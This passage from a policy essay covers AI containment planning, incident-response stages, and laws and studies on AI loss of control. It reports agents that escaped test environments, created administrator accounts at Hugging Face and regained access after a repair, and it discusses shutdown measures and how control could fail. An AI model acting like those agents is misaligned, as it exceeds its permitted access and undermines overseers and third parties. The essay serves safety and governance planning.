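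A threshold also needs a test that can detect when a model crosses it. In May 2026, METR warned that its time-horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, so a trigger set at 40 hours might never have gone off. Measuring one model also typically took METR at least one to two weeks.

### Triggers that don't wait for a measurement

Changes to the environment are easier to catch than changes in ability. OpenAI recommends that other organisations also use continuous automated red-teaming of their most important security guarantees. This can reveal a connection that somebody opens partway through a run, which a check before the run would miss. However, it covers only written guarantees, and a passing check doesn't show whether the engineer still reads the alerts.

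The billing company can't measure time horizons, but it could reopen its plan whenever one of these things happens:

- The developer replaces or updates the model.
- Somebody gives the agent a new tool, permission or source of data.
- More than five copies run at once.
- An automatic check fails, even if a colleague fixes the fault the same day.
- An alert arrives that nobody can explain.
- Three months pass without any of the above.

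The plan should also name the person who can keep the agent switched off until the review is finished. At Fukushima, the plant kept running while people reviewed the new estimate. The limit of five copies is arbitrary, but a stated limit that somebody has to notice when it is exceeded is better than an unstated assumption that only one copy runs.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. At the current rate, time horizons could increase tenfold between annual reviews. The law also requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. If a developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

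The law also gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but it defines such incidents narrowly. Most categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was injured in the Hugging Face break-in, so the developer probably would not have had to report it.

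New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in November 2026 that the law will apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, give them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Faster reporting helps other developers check whether they have the same fault. It helps the developer that had the incident less, because that developer should already have started reviewing its containment plan.

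Illinois goes further with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to a July 2026 summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor might have asked why AISI-style internet access was still open or why many runs shared one login. But an annual audit can be nearly a year out of date when someone relies on it, so it can't replace the developer's own triggers.

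It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act applies to internal tests. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers them. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, because their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

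The lawyers have a reasonable textual argument. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, and OpenAI describes the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack as a prototype it never intended to release. Under the same paragraph, the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents were acting on real systems. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, which does not describe an accident well. The Commission's case looks stronger for tests of models that were already on sale, because the exclusion applies only before release.

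If the exemption covers these tests, the Act would not require a developer to update the containment plan for an unreleased model, however capable it became. California's law avoids this gap by requiring a developer's framework to also address catastrophic risks from internal use of its models.

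## Plans for regaining control after containment fails

A developer with an up-to-date containment plan can still lose control of an agent, so the plan also needs to cover how people will find the agent, stop it and repair the damage. Most proposals for this response borrow their stages from ordinary cybersecurity.

| Stage | What responders do | What the stage assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Notice that an AI system is acting out of bounds | Somebody is monitoring the place where it acts |
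| Attribute | Work out which system it is and who runs it | The victim and the operator compare evidence |
| Contain | Stop the system from doing more harm | Responders can switch off or disconnect what it runs on |
| Remove | Delete stray copies, accounts and stolen passwords | Responders can find all of them |
| Recover | Restore services and let work resume | Clean backups exist, and the cause is gone |

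### OpenAI's shutdown in July

OpenAI's response to the break-in at Hugging Face tested several of these assumptions on a small scale. On 20 July, OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym evaluation runs and blocked new ones. Responders also removed 22 administrator accounts that OpenAI's agents had created. By 23 July, staff reported that all work involving the family of research models had stopped, and the company locked the weights. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the main research model and models derived from it. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more checkpoint (a version of a model saved during training) from the same family. This checkpoint had been handling little traffic.

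The report of 23 July was therefore incomplete for six days, even though OpenAI controlled the computers and was already searching them. There is no sign that anyone had hidden the checkpoint, and OpenAI reports no harm from it. But if a developer can miss a running copy in these conditions, a plan shouldn't assume that the developer knows where every copy is.

Finding every copy of a model is difficult partly because it is hard to decide what counts as a copy. Training produces many checkpoints, and researchers build new models from old ones, so a search for one model's name can miss closely related models. A developer could compare its list of running models with a separate record of which chips are in use, and investigate any chip whose work nobody can explain.

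Stopping the agents also doesn't remove what they leave behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model regained administrator access to OpenAI's package service, using material from the earlier activity. OpenAI later began rebuilding the affected cluster, database and storage from scratch, which is slower than fixing known problems but doesn't depend on finding every problem. The agents had also stored files on another company's service, so the clean-up extended beyond OpenAI's own machines.

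### RAND's study of emergency preparedness

A year before the break-in, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, studied how ready governments and developers were for such emergencies. Their study for RAND found gaps at several stages:

- Detection relied mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside checking. Models may also behave differently in tests, and people can run and modify open models with little oversight.
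- Companies' safety policies had no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.
- Ordinary security tools might not contain an advanced system, especially if it had gained control of substantial resources before anyone noticed.

The study recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. Developers should set out who escalates a warning and to whom, hold regular exercises, and prepare containment measures they can apply quickly and adapt. Governments should consider mandatory incident reporting, protect whistleblowers, and share information, including the location of computing power, with developers and other countries.

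Some of this has happened, since California now requires incident reports. But OpenAI was still developing severity-based triggers for misaligned behaviour in August 2026.

Without a shared definition, an emergency plan that takes effect on "loss of control" could also start with an argument about whether it applies. The Hugging Face break-in might qualify under the definition in RAND's study, which covers cases where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous system adequately, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. It would not qualify under the stricter definition used here, because OpenAI regained control in days and the harm was bearable. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) points out that laws and company policies already use the term without an agreed meaning that officials could act on.

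### Very costly or impossible

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. A response plan is useful only for the costly ones. For the others, infrastructure and institutions have to be changed beforehand so that people could still regain control, even at great cost.

The framework then divides the costly incidents by cause. An accidental loss of control might come from many systems interacting too fast for people to intervene. For such incidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash, because people can reset them quickly. In an adversarial loss of control, an AI system works against the response. Officials should escalate in steps and keep each step in place until they verify that the threat is gone.

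OpenAI's case doesn't fit neatly into either group. Its agents rebuilt their message board after a repair, as an adversary might, but they seem to have been trying to complete their tasks rather than to escape human control in general. In early July, OpenAI in effect used a quick reset, and its agents were soon back on the internet. This supports Gruetzemacher's rule that responders should remove a threat before relaxing containment. But responders may have to choose a response before they know what type of incident they face. The framework offers little help with that choice because it doesn't cover detection and verification.

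Its measures come in three classes, although Gruetzemacher concedes that the boundaries between them are unclear.

| Class | Typical measures | Who would bear most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Isolating a system, or at most closing one data centre | The operator and its customers |
| 1 | Shutting down cloud regions or parts of the network | Businesses and public services that depend on them |
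| 2 | Emergency shutdown of power or industrial production | Possibly billions of people |

OpenAI's response was class 0. The higher classes target the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity that AI systems need to keep operating. This approach is attractive because even a very capable system needs chips and power, so responders don't have to outwit it. But people need most of the same infrastructure. Gruetzemacher expects a class 2 shutdown to disrupt medical care, food and water, and would reserve it for an imminent loss of human power over the future. Responders also may not know which machines the system is using, and might have to shut down many unrelated ones.

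Gruetzemacher suggests using a class of measures when the incident's damage reaches roughly the damage that the measures would do. This leaves out two uncertainties, whether the alarm is real and whether the measures would work. A fuller rule would be to act if

*q* × *s* × *D* > *C*,

where *q* is the chance that the alarm is real, *s* is the share of the harm that the measures would prevent, *D* is the harm the incident would do if nobody intervened, and *C* is the harm the measures would do. Suppose a network shutdown would cost $10 billion and prevent 40% of the harm from a $100 billion incident. If officials are 50% sure that the alarm is real, the shutdown would prevent $20 billion of harm on average, which justifies it. At 20%, the figure is $8 billion, which doesn't. If hospitals and shops could work offline well enough to halve the cost of the shutdown, it would be justified even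 at 20%.

Gruetzemacher argues for making society more resilient because backup power and secure supplies of food and medicine would reduce the harm from a shutdown, and so make officials more willing to order one when they should. The dollar figures leave out an important objection, though. Even a power cut that saved many lives would kill some patients who depend on electrical equipment, without their consent. Planners should decide in advance which services will keep their power, because officials in a crisis would have little time to find out who depends on which services.

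For cases where regaining control would be impossible, Gruetzemacher wants experts to draw up an exhaustive list of the assumptions that recovery depends on. One example is that people can physically shut down all large-scale power generation and that no cyberattack can prevent this. Another is that robots stop working unless systems under human control regularly reauthorise them. Nobody could prove that such a list was complete, but engineers could start testing the assumptions already on it.

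Even very destructive measures might not work once a system had spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three that the United States might attempt alone at short notice: damaging electronics with nuclear explosions in space, shutting down the global internet, and using other AI systems to fight the rogue one. It judges none of them likely to be reliable. Exposing a tenth of the world's land to a strong enough electromagnetic pulse might take about 150 detonations, which other nuclear powers could easily mistake for an attack. The damage to power grids could also hinder people's response more than it hindered the AI system.

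### What exercises have shown

RAND has run exercises to explore how officials might handle such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four two-hour sessions, held over two months from spring 2025, in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers. They first heard about a cyberattack of unknown origin that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading worldwide.

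The participants' preferred response depended heavily on who was behind the attack. If it was China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter further aggression. If it was an AI system, they wanted China's help to stop the system spreading. They could hardly do both, so acting on the wrong attribution could have made the crisis much worse. They found some measures worth taking whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

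Participants also wanted to shut down vulnerable systems selectively, but thought the government had little ability to do so. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, and they would have needed help from the companies, some of them abroad, that built and ran those systems. They concluded that the United States had not done the thinking needed for a response plan.

These findings reflect what the participants thought was missing. The scenario began after AI agents had already spread in this way, so the findings aren't evidence that they could. Current or former government officials filled only 17 of the 50 places in the four sessions, and analysts filled the rest.

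Officials in Europe ran into similar problems with a different scenario. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three sessions with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional, state-backed AI model for cyberattacks, but nobody had lost control of the model itself. Participants had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's account of the risks, which might have been biased. The second half introduced an equally capable model that anyone could download, and the government lost the leverage it had had over a single developer.

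RAND held 52 discussion exercises across nine scenarios in a year, according to Girven. These exercises can reveal that nobody knows whom to call, but testing whether a shutdown order would work requires a drill on real systems, because participants in a discussion don't switch anything off.

AI companies hold exercises too. Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have been privately planning for the political backlash after a catastrophe. Much of this work aims to educate members of Congress and shape the laws that might follow. OpenAI told Curi that its teams work through a range of scenarios without treating them as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment. Planning for a backlash does little to help a company find and stop an agent, though it may be prudent for other reasons.

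### Whether governments could still act

Response plans for large incidents usually assume that a government can act once it decides to. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose that ability. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to developing more advanced AI, but much of the analysis also applies to milder restrictions.

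The main problem is finding the chips. Most AI computing power is in a fairly small number of large data centres, which makes it easier to monitor. Smuggling, secret military sites and ordinary sales to many small buyers could make it harder to track. By Barnett's estimate, a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but it may take only a few to run. Suppose the world has ten million AI chips and governments can locate 99% of them. The missing 100,000 would be enough to train a leading model even at the higher figure, or to run 12,500 copies of an existing one if each copy needed eight chips.

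Better training methods make the missing chips more useful. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that needs 100,000 chips today would need 1,000 after about four years at the slow rate, or a little over one year at the fast rate, assuming the same chips and the same training time. Governments would then have to monitor much smaller sites.

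The developer of a dangerous model may also be unable to prove that it has deleted every copy. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, because weights are easy to copy and training leaves many versions. OpenAI took from 20 to 29 July to account for one family of models on its own systems, and a rival government would have much less reason to accept such an account.

Barnett recommends locating existing chips, building location checks into new ones, and selling fewer chips directly to small buyers, who could rent computing power instead. Barnett also recommends that governments keep chip production concentrated, develop ways to monitor what chips are doing, and start talks between the United States and China. These measures would preserve the option of restraint without requiring governments to use it. One drawback is that limiting sales would give large cloud companies more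 power over who can use AI. Barnett admits that nobody can identify the point at which control becomes impossible, so the case for acting now depends on caution.

Governments also need legal authority and someone to exercise it. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). In the United States, CNAS (2025), a think tank, found that the government's AI Action Plan left unclear who had authority and how agencies would carry it out. A proposed US law would require a kill switch for advanced AI. Curi reports that the bill has support from both parties and parts of the industry, but that experts doubt anyone could turn off all AI systems.

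### Too early, or the wrong priority

Some people think planning for rogue AI is premature. Mapping Ignorance's *The ‘WarGames’ problem* (2026), an essay prompted by the year's hacking incidents, says in its title that AI agents "don't go rogue". The incidents give sceptics some support, because developers could stop their agents once they understood what was happening and decided to act. Smith and colleagues reply that the effects of advanced AI are too uncertain for governments to manage mainly through laws made in advance. They expect policy to develop largely through crises, so contingency plans are useful even if nobody can predict the particular crisis.

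The objection is stronger against some plans than others. One can reasonably doubt whether governments should spend much money now on preparing to cut a country's power because of AI, but an inventory of running models is harder to call premature because OpenAI needed one in July.

Others worry that response planning distracts from prevention. Vermeer concludes that prevention matters most because reliable countermeasures are lacking. Barnett argues that not training a dangerous model would be far easier than controlling every computer that could run it. A response plan might also make a developer more willing to take risks, much as having a human overseer can make a faulty system look acceptable.

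Gruetzemacher replies that research already focuses almost entirely on alignment and prevention, and that work on resilience can begin without slowing AI development or solving alignment. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* also supports a combined approach, since prevention may fail. Neither reply shows how to divide a limited budget, but some measures serve both purposes. Keeping track of chips, for example, could help governments prevent dangerous training and find an escaped system.

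*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* adds that defences strong enough to stop a hostile AI system would also protect against people who misuse AI, including models that anyone can download, which containment at the developer can't do. No one knows whether any defence would hold against a system far more capable than people, but some defences would be useful anyway. For example, reliable backup power would make hospitals safer in an ordinary storm.
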